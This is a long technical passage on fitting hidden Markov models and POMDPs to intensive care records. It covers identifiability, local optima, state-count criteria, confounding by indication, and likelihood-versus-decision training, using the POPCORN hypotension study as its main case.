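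Identifiability can fail in a model with two states where the record shows only whether the pressure was low, and each patient is equally likely to be in either state every hour, regardless of earlier states. If the pressure is low 90 per cent of the time in one state and 10 per cent in the other, half of all readings are low. The same is true if the figures are 70 and 30 per cent, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. HMMs usually avoid this problem because patients stay in a state for a while, so low readings come in runs that carry information about the states.

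Allman and colleagues proved how many consecutive readings are enough. For an HMM with $r$ states and a measurement with $\kappa$ possible values, $2k+1$ readings in a row determine the parameters if

$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1}\ge r.$$

The expression on the left is the number of different tallies that $k$ readings can give. With five states and a measurement that is either low or normal, $k$ must be 4, so the theorem requires nine consecutive readings. If the measurement has three possible values, the theorem requires five readings, and with five possible values, it requires three.

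The theorem holds "generically", which means for all parameters except a set with zero volume. The coin-toss model belongs to that set. Exceptions can be more common in related models. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no measurements. It can produce only a 13-dimensional family of distributions, so infinitely many values of its 14 parameters give the same data. Counting parameters would not reveal this, because 14 is less than the 15 dimensions of the data.

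The theorem's assumptions matter more for a clinical model than its exceptions. It assumes that the number of states is known, that the chain does not include treatments, and that the data came from an HMM. Intensive care patients do not really move among exactly five conditions with bell-shaped measurements. An identifiability theorem can therefore show that there is a single best HMM to estimate, but that HMM may still describe the patients poorly.

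Real datasets are also finite, which makes states with similar measurements hard to recover. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, studied models with bell-shaped measurements of known spread. They bound the error in the states' averages by a multiple of

$$\frac{h}{\Delta^{2s-2}},$$

where $h$ is the distance between the fitted and the true distribution of the measurements, $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two states' averages, and $s$ is the number of states in the largest tight cluster. If four states form two close pairs, $s$ is 2, and halving the gap multiplies the bound by 4. If all four lie close together, halving the gap multiplies it by 64. Since $h$ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, keeping the same bound would take 16 times as many patients in the one case and 4,096 times as many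 in the other. A model whose states overlap heavily can thus match the measurements well while its states remain very uncertain.

Fitting too many states causes a different problem, because two fitted states may then represent the same true state. Suppose patients in shock have a 10 per cent chance of leaving it each hour, and the model splits shock into states A and B with identical measurements. In the first version of the model, a patient in A stays there with probability 0.9 and never moves to B. In the second, the patient stays in A with probability 0.1 and moves to B with probability 0.8. Any possible record has the same probability under both versions. But the expected stay in A is 10 hours in the first and about 1.1 hours in the second, so a clinician who checks lengths of stay would accept one version and object to the other. Pham and colleagues show that the individual rows of the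 transition table for split states need not be identifiable, and they give bounds for the combined probabilities instead. They don't recommend any particular reading of the individual rows.

### Restarts, resampling and the number of states

Expectation-maximisation improves the fit at each round and stops when it can improve no further. It may stop at a local optimum, a solution that fits better than any similar one but worse than the best one. For example, if patients fall into three tight groups, with pressures near 50, 60 and 120 mmHg, the procedure can end with one bell curve stretched over the two lower groups and two curves sharing the group at 120. Moving one of those two curves down to 60 would improve the fit, but the fit would first get worse as the curve passed through pressures that no patient has.

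Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* that bad local optima can exist even with infinite data. They studied mixtures of bell curves, which are HMMs without memory, and the result holds for three or more components even when the groups are well separated and equally common. These optima can fit worse than the best solution by any amount, and the probability that a random start leads to a bad one approaches 1 as the number of components grows. The result does not carry over directly to HMMs, which also use the order of the measurements, but it gives little reason to trust a fit from a single random start.

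The usual remedy is to fit the model many times from different starting values and keep the best run. Futoma and colleagues used 25 restarts. *Five-year trajectories of multimorbidity patterns in an elderly Mediterranean population*, an HMM study of patients with several chronic diseases, used 100 and noted that even this does not guarantee the best solution. The true success rate isn't known in advance, but if one start in 20 led to the best solution, 25 starts would miss it with probability $0.95^{25}$, or 28 per cent, and 100 starts with probability 0.6 per cent.

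Keeping only the best run can hide other runs that fit almost equally well but have different states. In that case, a clinician who approves of the best run's states is approving one of several candidates. To compare runs, researchers first have to match their states, because the same state can have a different label in each run. *State-specific disruptions of dynamic functional connectivity in young migraine without aura*, a study of brain scans, used ten starts and paired each state with the most similar state in the other runs. With enough data, the runs may agree, as they did in *Canonical Hidden Markov Model Networks for studying M/EEG*, which used an unusually large set of brain recordings.

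Unlike restarts, which reuse the same data, refitting the model on random subsamples can show whether a state depends on a few unusual patients. *Progression of type 1 diabetes from latency to symptomatic disease* describes 1,900 fits, with 100 random subsamples for each number of states from 2 to 20. Each participant's whole history was in either the training data or the test data. *Understanding Long-Term Dynamics of Individual Metro Usage* (2026), though not a medical study, used a stricter version that drew 20 new groups of 500 passengers, excluded everyone from the original fit, and matched the new states to the original ones.

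A state that persists through both procedures is a stable feature of the dataset and the model. It may still be wrong, because every run uses the same measurements and assumptions. Anything that influenced the doctors but is missing from the records is also missing from all 1,900 fits.

The number of states is a further choice. More states always allow a closer fit, so researchers use criteria that add a penalty. Two common ones are

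$$\text{AIC}=-2\log L+2p,\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log T,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of observations. The model with the lowest value wins. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested them on simulated animal movements with exactly two true states. They generated 100 datasets of 5,000 observations for each of eight scenarios and fitted models with two to five states, using 150 random starts each time. In seven scenarios the data had a feature that the fitted model ignored.

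| Feature that the fitted model ignored | BIC chose two states (%) | AIC chose two states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 37 |
| Outliers in 0.5 per cent of the data | 30 | 0 |
| Emission distribution of the wrong shape | 0 | 0 |
| Daily rhythm | 14 | 0 |
| Differences between individuals | 79 | 3 |
| Changing chance of leaving a state | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence on the last two states | 2 | 0 |
| Gradual drift within a state | 5 | 0 |

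Pohle and colleagues explain that extra states in a hidden Markov model (HMM) account for structure in the data that the model has no other way to represent. Intensive care data have this kind of structure because patients differ, their measurements drift, and their chance of recovery changes with time. An HMM can therefore acquire a state that compensates for one of its wrong assumptions, and a clinician may give this state a medical name.

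Other criteria for choosing the number of states have their own biases. Pohle and colleagues also tried ICL, which favours clearly separated states. It found two states in nearly all runs of most scenarios, but this preference can also make it merge real states whose measurements overlap. *Are Information criteria good enough* (2023) tested criteria on simulated data with three true states and 250 observations. AIC chose the right number in 87 per cent of runs and BIC in 49 per cent, while ICL always chose two states and a criterion called WAIC always chose one.

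Pohle and colleagues conclude that no formal rule will reliably give a sensible number of states, and they advise researchers to add expert knowledge and checks of the model's fit. This advice is reasonable, but it makes later inspection of the model less informative. If researchers chose five states because those states looked medically sensible, that appearance is no longer independent evidence for the model. The same applies when researchers use expert opinion to fit the model. In *Expert-Guided POMDP Learning for Data-Efficient Modeling in Healthcare* (2025), Locatelli, Hommersom and colleagues added imaginary cases derived from an expert's model and obtained a "clinically coherent" POMDP for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles.

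### When sicker patients get the drug

Confounding by indication can make a well-fitted table wrong about a drug's effect. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Without treatment, average MAP an hour later would be 55 mmHg in the severe group and 75 mmHg in the mild group. A vasopressor raises MAP by 8 mmHg in both groups. Doctors give it to 80 of the severe patients and 10 of the mild ones.

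| | Treated patients | Untreated patients | Average MAP, treated | Average MAP, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 20 | 63 | 55 |
| Mild | 10 | 90 | 83 | 75 |
| All | 90 | 110 | 65.2 | 71.4 |

The treated average is (80 × 63 + 10 × 83) / 90 = 65.2, and the untreated average is (20 × 55 + 90 × 75) / 110 = 71.4. A model that ignores severity would conclude that the drug lowers pressure by about 6 mmHg. (Wrong treatment times in the records can cause a similar reversal.)

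An HMM can do better if one of its states captures severity. Comparing treated with untreated patients within each state then gives 63 against 55 mmHg and 83 against 75 mmHg. The reversal disappears, and the estimated effect is the correct 8 mmHg. This is an advantage of modelling hidden states, because earlier measurements may reveal severity even if nobody recorded it directly.

The state has to capture severity quite accurately, though. Suppose it is right for 80 per cent of the patients in each group, whatever their treatment. The "severe" state then contains 80 severe patients and 20 mild ones. Pressure in this state averages 63.6 mmHg for treated patients and 65.6 for untreated ones. In the "mild" state the averages are 69.7 and 73.9, so the drug still seems to lower pressure in both states. If the state is right for 95 per cent of patients, the drug seems to raise pressure by 4.3 mmHg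 in the severe state and 2.3 in the mild one. A clinician would probably accept both effects because they have the right direction, but the first is about half the true effect and the second is less than a third of it.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the general reason. A model learned from records estimates

$$p(x'\mid x,u)=\sum_z p(x'\mid x,z,u)\,p(z\mid x,u),$$

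where $x$ is the recorded condition, $u$ the treatment, $x'$ the next condition and $z$ the factor missing from the record. The trouble lies in the last term, which is the probability of $z$ among patients whom doctors chose to treat in this way. In the example, severe cases make up 89 per cent of the treated patients but 50 per cent of all patients. The record therefore gives 0.89 × 63 + 0.11 × 83 = 65.2 mmHg for the drug. Treating everyone would give 0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 83 = 73, against 65 if nobody were treated.

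If severity is missing, the records may be compatible with opposite conclusions. One possibility is that all 200 patients are alike and their final pressures differ by chance. Treated patients end at 63 mmHg in 89 per cent of cases and at 83 in the rest, while untreated patients end at 55 in 18 per cent of cases and at 75 in the rest. In that case, withholding the drug is better. Another possibility is that severity explains these differences, as in the table, and giving the drug is better. Both explanations fit the same record of treatments and resulting pressures.

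Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, trained several models that all fit the records but made different assumptions about a missing factor, then measured how much the models disagreed about the value of each treatment. In a sepsis simulator, they hid each patient's diabetes from the learning algorithm but not from the simulated doctors. More data did not reduce the disagreement, which was greatest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose results the hidden diabetes confounded. The researchers also removed known factors one at a time from records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays. Hiding a patient's age caused more disagreement than hiding an orthopaedic diagnosis. A clinician with only one of these models would not see this disagreement, because each model fits the data and is internally consistent.

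Correcting the estimate requires additional information. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's method uses proxy variables, which are recorded measurements related closely enough to the missing factor to recover its influence on the rewards. Futoma and colleagues did not attempt a correction. They write that their model "implicitly assumes no hidden confounding" and use the POMDP only as a convenient summary of each patient's history.

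### Better fit, worse decisions

Futoma and colleagues showed in simulations that the best-fitting HMM can be the wrong one to use. The standard approach, two-stage training, first finds the HMM with the highest likelihood and then plans treatment with it. Their method, POPCORN, instead trains the model for likelihood and for the estimated value of its policy at the same time.

Futoma and colleagues tested each method on the tiger problem, a classic POMDP exercise in which a player faces two doors, one hiding a tiger. The reward is 1 for opening the safe door, −5 for opening the other, and −0.1 for listening for a clue. Each method learned from 1,000 recorded games, in which the player listened five times and then acted at random, and the resulting policies were evaluated in 1,000 new games. The researchers made the model slightly wrong in three ways.

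In one version, each listen produces two numbers. One indicates the safe door and varies around 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other is irrelevant and varies around 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Describing all the combinations would take four states, but the model has two, so it must choose. If the states follow the irrelevant number, the other one has to be described by a single broad curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.5^2}=0.58$. If they follow the useful number, the broad curve has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.5^2}=0.51$. Comparing the products of the standard deviations gives

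$$\frac{0.3\times 0.51}{0.1\times 0.58}\approx 2.6,$$

which means that following the irrelevant number makes the readings roughly 2.6 times as probable at each listen, and over 100 times as probable after five. Two-stage training accordingly had the best likelihood and a poor policy. The pattern remained when Futoma and colleagues added more irrelevant numbers, up to 16 in total.

In another version, both numbers have a standard deviation of 0.3, but the useful one is missing from 80 per cent of listens. If the model's states track a number, each available reading of it becomes about 1.9 times as probable. Over five listens, this gain occurs five times for the irrelevant number and only once on average for the useful one. Futoma and colleagues compare this with hospital records, where routine vital signs are plentiful and an important laboratory result may be rare. Training an HMM for likelihood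 favours states built around whatever the ward measures most often.

The remaining version has enough states but the wrong kind of curve. Each listen gives one number $o$, and across all games these numbers follow the mixture

$$0.5\,\mathcal{N}(0,\,0.1^2)+0.5\,\mathcal{N}(1,\,1^2),$$

half from a narrow curve around 0 and half from a wide curve around 1. The safe door determines only the sign. If the first door is safe, all readings are negative, and if the second is safe, all are positive. A player who knew this could open the right door after a single listen. The fitted model has two states, as it should, but describes each by a bell curve, and no bell curve stops at zero.

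| | Average log-likelihood | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | −0.76 | −0.57 |
| POPCORN | −0.92 | 0.50 |
| Manual solution | −0.95 | 0.20 |

Two-stage training recovered the two components almost perfectly, with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. It had the best likelihood of the three but the worst policy, because its states separate readings by whether they came from the narrow or the wide curve, and the player needs to know whether a reading was negative or positive.

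Readings of −0.05 and 0.05 point to different doors with certainty. The narrow curve is 15 times as high as the wide one at −0.05 and 14 times as high at 0.05, so the model concludes from both, with nearly equal confidence, that it is in the narrow state. Readings from the narrow curve are negative half the time, so knowing the state doesn't help in choosing a door, and opening one at random loses 2 on average. The wide state is more informative, since 84 per cent of its readings are positive, but opening the second door there earns only 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5, or about 0.05.

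POPCORN's curves were more spread out and fitted the readings less well, but they separated the two doors better. For the manual solution, Futoma and colleagues used the true answers to group the readings by safe door, then calculated each group's mean and variance. The resulting curves are centred near −0.19 and 0.84, with standard deviations of about 0.30 and 0.86. A reading of 0.05 is about three times as likely under the curve for the wrong door as under the curve for the right one. States that correspond exactly to the truth can therefore mislead if their distributions have the wrong shape. POPCORN did better by adjusting the curves to suit the decision.

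A sepsis simulator provided a harder test. It has 1,440 possible states, eight treatments and at most 20 steps, with a reward of 1 or −1 given only at the end. Futoma and colleagues added noise to its five measurements, generated 2,500 patient courses and fitted models with five states, a number they call somewhat arbitrary. Each learned state therefore represented 288 true states on average. The simulated doctors chose the best treatment 86 per cent of the time, so the data contained many good examples. Yet the two-stage policy barely beat random treatment, which had a value of −0.72. POPCORN's policies were better but far from optimal. A model trained only to maximise the value of its policy did about as well as POPCORN but fitted the measurements much worse.

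These problems are artificial, and Futoma and colleagues designed the tiger versions to produce the conflict between likelihood and reward. A bell-curve model with four states could describe the first version completely. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a review, notes that learning from single steps is optimal in theory from a Bayesian point of view. The conflict, known as objective mismatch, arises when the model is too simple or there is too little data. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes tests of whether models with a higher likelihood earn more reward in two standard control tasks. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) trained predictions to improve the decisions based on them, and lost less reward than with two-stage training.

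Evidence also comes from an Indian public health programme that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, described in *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). Many of the women stop listening, and health workers have time to phone only some of them. The model for choosing whom to phone is about as readable as a model can be. A mother is in one of two observed states, engaged or not engaged, and four probabilities describe how she moves between them with and without a call. A neural network predicts these probabilities from facts such as her age and education.

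The researchers randomly assigned 9,000 mothers to three equal groups. In two of them, health workers phoned 300 mothers a week for six weeks. In one group, they chose whom to call using a network trained to predict the mothers' behaviour. In the other, they used the same network trained to maximise the estimated benefit of the calls. Summed over the weeks, the group without calls had 1,765 drops in engagement. Calls based on the network trained for prediction prevented 181 of them, or 10 per cent, and calls based on the network trained for benefit prevented 560, or 31 per cent.

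There are only enough calls each week for a tenth of the mothers, so accurate predictions about most of the others make no difference. The model needs to identify the mothers who would respond to a call. In an earlier study of the same kind of problem, *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), two-stage training had the smallest prediction error but made worse decisions in every setting. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) used data from the deployed system and found that better overall accuracy can even accompany worse performance. The trial tested phone calls rather than vasopressors, and its model has no hidden states. But it shows that accuracy and decision quality can conflict outside simulations, even when the model's probabilities are readable.

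### Which faults a reader would find

Inspecting a white-box model can at least reveal some of its faults. A deep Q-network trained on the same 200 patients would learn from the same confounded comparison without displaying the two averages.

A reversed drug effect is the easiest kind of error to deal with, because any intensivist knows that vasopressors raise blood pressure. She can also guess why the model shows the opposite and suggest a measurement of severity that it lacks. Duplicate states are also easy to spot. In Pohle and colleagues' scenario where the chance of leaving a state changes, two states in the three-state model had averages of 0.54 and 0.47, and both were versions of one true state with an average of 0.50.

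A reader who knows which measurement matters would also reject the first two tiger models on inspection. The useful number would average near 0.5 in both states, so she could see that the model doesn't distinguish between the doors. The clinical equivalent is a pair of states that differ in heart rate but have the same lactate. A reader who didn't know that lactate matters could mistake the difference in heart rate for a discovery.

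In the wrong-likelihood problem, a careful reader who inspected the curves would prefer the model with the worse policy, because the two-stage curves closely match a histogram of the readings and POPCORN's do not. She could still find the fault by working through a few belief updates for games in which she knows the safe door. Readings of −0.05 and 0.05 should lead to opposite beliefs, and in the two-stage model they don't. This test is easy with an HMM, but in medicine it requires patients whose true condition is known from another source.

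Readers can't tell from a model's parameter table that fitting stopped at a poor local optimum, and they may not be able to detect a hidden confounder from it either. Detecting a poor optimum requires other runs, while detecting a confounder requires other models or information from outside the records. A drug effect that has been only partly corrected for confounding is the hardest error to catch. A clinician will question a table in which a vasopressor lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg. But if the table shows it raising pressure by 2.3 mmHg in mild cases, she has no reason to suspect that the true figure is 8 mmHg.

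## The hypotension study: inspecting learned blood pressure distributions

Futoma and colleagues could run each policy in their simulations and measure its true value. They could not do this with hospital patients, so their study of low blood pressure combines estimates of policy value with less direct evidence, including plots of the learned states. The training method comes from a workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Prediction-Constrained POMDPs* (2018), in which they argued that a POMDP could learn to ignore patterns in the measurements that interfere with two-stage training.

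### The training objective

POPCORN looks for the best-fitting HMM among those that lead to a good enough policy:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi_\theta)\ge\epsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the log-likelihood, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that comes from planning with the model, $V$ for the policy's estimated value, and $\epsilon$ for a minimum value that an expert would set. Such constrained problems are hard to solve directly, so Futoma and colleagues maximised a weighted sum instead. For the hospital data it was

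$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\left(V(\pi_\theta)-\frac{4}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}(\theta)}}\right),$$

where ESS is the effective sample size. They divided the log-likelihood by the number of measurements, which makes $\lambda$ fairly easy to interpret. At $\lambda=0.032$, the training will accept a model that makes each measurement about 3 per cent less probable on average, if the estimated value rises by one unit in return. One unit is the reward for an immediate hour at the target pressure. At $\lambda=0.316$ it will accept 27 per cent. The researchers tried both settings and a smaller one, 0.0032.

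Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives two-stage training. Value-only training, the other comparison method, leaves out the likelihood and optimises only the estimated value of the policy. All three methods produce an HMM of the same form, so they are equally "white box".

To estimate the value of a policy, Futoma and colleagues used a variant of importance sampling that weights each hour's reward separately:

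$$V=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_n r_{nt}\,\rho_{nt}}{\sum_n\rho_{nt}}.$$

Here $r_{nt}$ is the reward of patient $n$ at hour $t$, and the weight $\rho_{nt}$ multiplies the ratios of new to old treatment probabilities only up to that hour. A patient's first two days therefore still count even if there is a disagreement on day three. The estimates from the hospital data still varied too much to be usable, so the researchers added two safeguards.

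The objective penalizes a low effective sample size. Raising the effective sample size from 100 to 400 improves the objective as much as raising the estimated value by 0.2 units. However, the formula sums the effective sample size over all the hours of the stay, so a total of 710 could mean that the estimate rests on only ten patients in each of 71 hours.

The other safeguard bars the policy from recommending treatments that clinicians gave less than 3 per cent of the time in similar circumstances. The researchers estimated this frequency from the 100 most similar patient-hours in the records, so a treatment usually needs at least three precedents among them. The measure of similarity reflects clinical judgement, as an intensivist helped to construct it. It gives a weight of 5 to MAP, urine output and the Glasgow coma score (a scale of consciousness) but only 1 to the platelet count. The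 ban also limits each ratio in a patient's weight to 1/0.03, or about 33.

### The patients and the reward

The data cover 10,142 stays from MIMIC-III by adults who had at least three MAP readings below 65 mmHg in their first 72 hours. The records start one hour after admission and continue in hourly steps until discharge or hour 72, so a stay contains at most 71 treatment decisions. A critical care physician advised the researchers that most acute hypotension would appear early in a stay. For cross-validation, the researchers split the stays into five test sets and, for each one, trained the models on the other stays.

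The nine measurements are MAP, heart rate, urine output, lactate, the coma score, creatinine, bilirubin, platelets and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. If an hour contained several readings, the researchers kept the latest, so a drop in pressure that recovered within the hour could disappear from the data. They sorted fluid doses into none, 200–500, 500–1,000 and 1,000–2,000 millilitres an hour, and vasopressor doses into none and four ranges.

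The reward reaches its maximum at a MAP of 65 mmHg, changes slope at 60 and 55, and does not penalize treatment. An hour at 65 mmHg therefore earns the same reward without drugs as on the highest vasopressor dose, although vasopressors have a variety of adverse effects (*Inference for relative sparsity*, 2023). A policy could score well by overtreating patients, and no emission plot would show it.

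### Three sets of curves

For each training method, Futoma and colleagues plotted the MAP curves in a grid of 20 panels, with a row for each vasopressor dose and a column for each fluid dose. Each panel has five curves, one for each state, on an axis labelled from 40 to 100 mmHg.

The blood pressure distributions of the two-stage model's states overlap heavily. Suppose two states have average pressures of 70 and 72 mmHg and standard deviations of 9 mmHg. If the model considers them equally probable beforehand, a reading of 58 mmHg raises the probability of the lower state only from 50 to 58 per cent. The model's belief about the patient's state hardly responds to blood pressure, so Futoma and colleagues expect the two-stage policy to recommend similar treatment for most patients.

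Value-only training produced states that are often far apart. Suppose two states have average MAPs of 50 and 90 mmHg, each with a standard deviation of 3. A reading of 69 gives the lower state a probability of 99 per cent, and a reading of 71 gives it 1 per cent. MAP can easily change by 2 mmHg from one hour to the next, but in this model such a change could switch the patient from one treatment to another. In the plots for heart rate, lactate and urine output, the value-only curves are sometimes so narrow that they are nearly a single point. For lactate, such a curve implies that all patients in the state have practically the same level. A clinician would be right to object to this, because any other lactate reading rules the state out, whatever the remaining measurements suggest.

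POPCORN's curves lie between the other two patterns. If two states had averages of 60 and 80 mmHg and standard deviations of 9, for example, a reading of 58 would raise the probability of the lower state from 50 to 95 per cent, while a reading of 70 would leave it at 50. A policy based on these states can treat patients differently according to their blood pressure, while borderline readings still leave the state uncertain. Of the three patterns, this one looks most like how a clinician might describe patients.

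However, these interpretations rely on the plots Futoma and colleagues published, which cover only four of the nine measurements (MAP, heart rate, lactate and urine output), or 400 of the model's 900 curves. The two-stage states could overlap on all four and still differ clearly in creatinine or level of consciousness. Two-stage training would tend to build states around such measurements if they predict the record well, as it did with the irrelevant numbers in the tiger problem. Those states would be distinct, but not in a way that helps with blood pressure. The published figures also omit the transition probabilities, so a reader can't work out the full response to a dose or how long patients stay in a state.

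The reader also can't match POPCORN's curves to its policy, because they come from models trained with different values of $\lambda$. The emission plots use $\lambda=0.032$, and the plot of treatment probabilities uses $\lambda=0.316$. The second model gave ten times as much weight to policy value, so its states may well be further apart than those in the emission plots.

### Forecasts, treatments and a second reward

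Futoma and colleagues compared the three methods in other ways that help to interpret the curves.

| | Two-stage | POPCORN | Value-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the MAP plots | Overlap heavily | In between | Far apart |
| Forecasts up to 12 hours ahead | Generally best | Often close to two-stage if $\lambda$ is small | Far worse |
| Average treatment probabilities | More cautious than clinicians | Closest to clinicians | Similar to POPCORN |
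| Estimated value with the MAP reward | Much lower than POPCORN | High, and higher for larger $\lambda$ | High |
| Estimated value with a lactate reward | Reasonably good | Reasonably good | Substantially worse |

The value-only model had the most distinct states but made the worst forecasts. For MAP and urine output, it predicted values far outside the range of the data, with errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other methods. The logarithms may be part of the reason. With the conversion figures used earlier ($m=4.3$, $s=0.2$), a fitted mean of 20 corresponds to a pressure of about 4,000 mmHg. A curve there would not appear on an axis that stops near 100, so a reader who looked only at the visible curves could miss the model's worst mistake, which is obvious in the forecasts.

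Good forecasts don't show that a model's states are useful. Models trained in two stages generally forecast best, even though their states barely distinguish one patient's blood pressure from another's. A model can forecast well with such states because an intensive care patient's blood pressure an hour from now is usually close to the average for such patients, so a broad distribution around that average is seldom far wrong.

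The two-stage policy gave lower probabilities to the more aggressive treatments, which is consistent with the researchers' reading of the curves. But the plots show only averages over patients, separately for fluids and vasopressors. Two policies could both give vasopressors in 10 per cent of hours, but to different patients. POPCORN's similarity to the clinicians is also weak evidence that its states make sense, because the 3 per cent ban and the penalty for a low effective sample size both push the policy towards what clinicians already do.

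The lactate experiment is more informative. Futoma and colleagues kept each model's states and transition probabilities, replaced the MAP reward with a penalty for high lactate, and planned a new policy. If the states describe patients, they should remain useful for a related goal. The value-only model lost its advantage, which suggests that its widely separated states were tailored to the MAP reward. POPCORN's states did better, although the test was fairly gentle because low pressure and high lactate often occur together. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) write in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* that POPCORN's approach fails to generalise to rewards very different from the training reward. They argue for this criticism but did not test it directly, since their comparisons did not include POPCORN.

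Futoma and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to learn a policy as good as the clinicians' or slightly better. This cautious claim depends on the off-policy estimates rather than on the plots.

### How much data each curve has

Clinicians gave neither fluids nor vasopressors at about 85 per cent of the time points, but the model still has a full set of curves for each of the other 19 treatments. For every measurement, five curves therefore describe 85 per cent of the data, and the other 95 describe the remaining 15 per cent. On average, a curve for untreated patients is based on 108 times as much data as a curve for treated ones.

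A related study allows a rough estimate of the number of hours behind each curve. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) prepared its data in the same way and had 555,196 hourly steps from 11,739 stays, or about 47 per stay. At the same average, the 10,142 stays in *POPCORN* would contain about 480,000 hours, and a training set with four-fifths of those hours would include about 58,000 treated hours. That is roughly 600 hours for each of the 95 treated curves, compared with 65,000 for each of the five untreated ones.

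Six hundred hours would be enough for a decent estimate of average MAP, but the treatments are not equally common. Suppose 1 per cent of the treated hours combine a large fluid dose with a very high vasopressor dose. Each of the five curves for this combination then has about 115 hours of data. If clinicians measure lactate in one hour out of ten, each lactate curve has about 12 values. The hours are also not independent, because many come from the same patients. If the 115 hours come from ten patients whose typical pressures differ with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the standard error of the average is about $8/\sqrt{10}=2.5$ mmHg, and a 95 per cent interval extends about 5 mmHg in each direction. An error of 5 mmHg was enough to reverse the recommendation in the earlier example with the shock and stable states.

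The plots don't show how much data each curve is based on. Every curve encloses the same area whether it summarises 65,000 hours or 12, and the smooth bell shapes look equally reliable in every panel. Futoma and colleagues publish a separate chart of how often clinicians gave each treatment, but a clinician would have to compare it with the grid panel by panel. Adding confidence bands, or just printing the number of patients beside each curve, would help more.

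Sparse data also make it doubtful that a state means the same thing in different panels. The model estimates the average MAP in state 3 separately for each treatment, and only the transition probabilities link state 3 across treatments. With a rare treatment, that link may be weak, and state 3 could have the lowest pressure in one panel and the highest in another. A clinician who has named a state "shock" from the untreated panel should check whether the name fits the other panels.

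The 3 per cent ban reduces the harm, since the policy can't recommend a rare treatment where it has too few precedents. But the model still uses the sparse curves to update its belief about patients who have just received such a treatment, and these are often the sickest patients.

Locatelli and colleagues showed in a simulation that the usual fitting procedure can do badly with very little data. They simulated an illness with three states (healthy, sick and critical) and two treatments, and fitted a POMDP to three patient records of five steps each. The total error in the transition probabilities was 0.43 with ordinary fitting and 0.18 when they added imaginary cases based on expert knowledge. They also measured how much the true and fitted distributions of measurements differed in the sick state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It was 2.63 with the added cases but infinite with ordinary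 fitting, which means that the fitted distribution practically ruled out measurements that do occur. With ten noisier records, the added cases reduced the transition error only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26. The "expert" was unusually well informed, because the researchers had trained it on a larger dataset from the same simulator.

This model, like the POMDP of Li, Komorowski and Faisal, had only one distribution of measurements per state, regardless of treatment. In the hypotension study, that design would have given each curve far more data. An intermediate option would be to estimate a common average for each state and let each treatment shift it, keeping the shifts small unless the data support larger ones.

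Missing laboratory results are another problem. *POPCORN* leaves them out of the likelihood, which is reasonable if the absence of a test has nothing to do with what it would have shown. But doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so the recorded values probably come from sicker patients. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) shows that wrong assumptions about why data are missing may lead to wrong models and worse policies, though it assumes that the transition probabilities are known and leaves the extension to POMDPs for later. The forecasts in *POPCORN* don't show whether omitting the missing results harmed the model, because Futoma and colleagues could score them only against measured values.

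### Clinicians and later studies

Clinicians helped design the study, but Futoma and colleagues do not report asking any of them to name the learned states or rate their plausibility. They call the plots exploratory and leave the review of individual patients to future work with clinical partners. The comments on overlap and separation are the researchers' own. These comments are sensible but mostly statistical, since someone could make them about any five curves without knowing that the measurement was blood pressure.

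Later work from the same Harvard group involved clinicians more but did not use an HMM. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. They reduced 102,844 time points to 19 groups of patients and four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. Each group has a table of average measurements and a recommendation, so a clinician can review the whole policy in one sitting. In response to clinicians' feedback, the researchers added patient features and restricted the analysis to patients with a MAP below 65 mmHg.

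The review raised medical questions about specific groups of patients. Patients in one group had already received large doses of fluids and vasopressors and were breathing a high concentration of oxygen. The policy recommended more of both, but clinicians might hesitate for fear of fluid entering the lungs. In the two groups with the most severe hypotension, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been beyond help, so that no option looked better than another. Off-policy evaluation was also more reliable, with effective sample sizes between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The researchers attribute this to making recommendations only where clinicians had already chosen different treatments.

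Other studies of hypotension borrowed Futoma and colleagues' data preparation but used fewer treatments. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) uses four levels each of fluids and vasopressors, for 16 combinations. *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (2022) uses Futoma and colleagues' code to convert drug doses, but its only treatment decision is whether to give a vasopressor. Having fewer treatments leaves more data for each but makes the advice less detailed.

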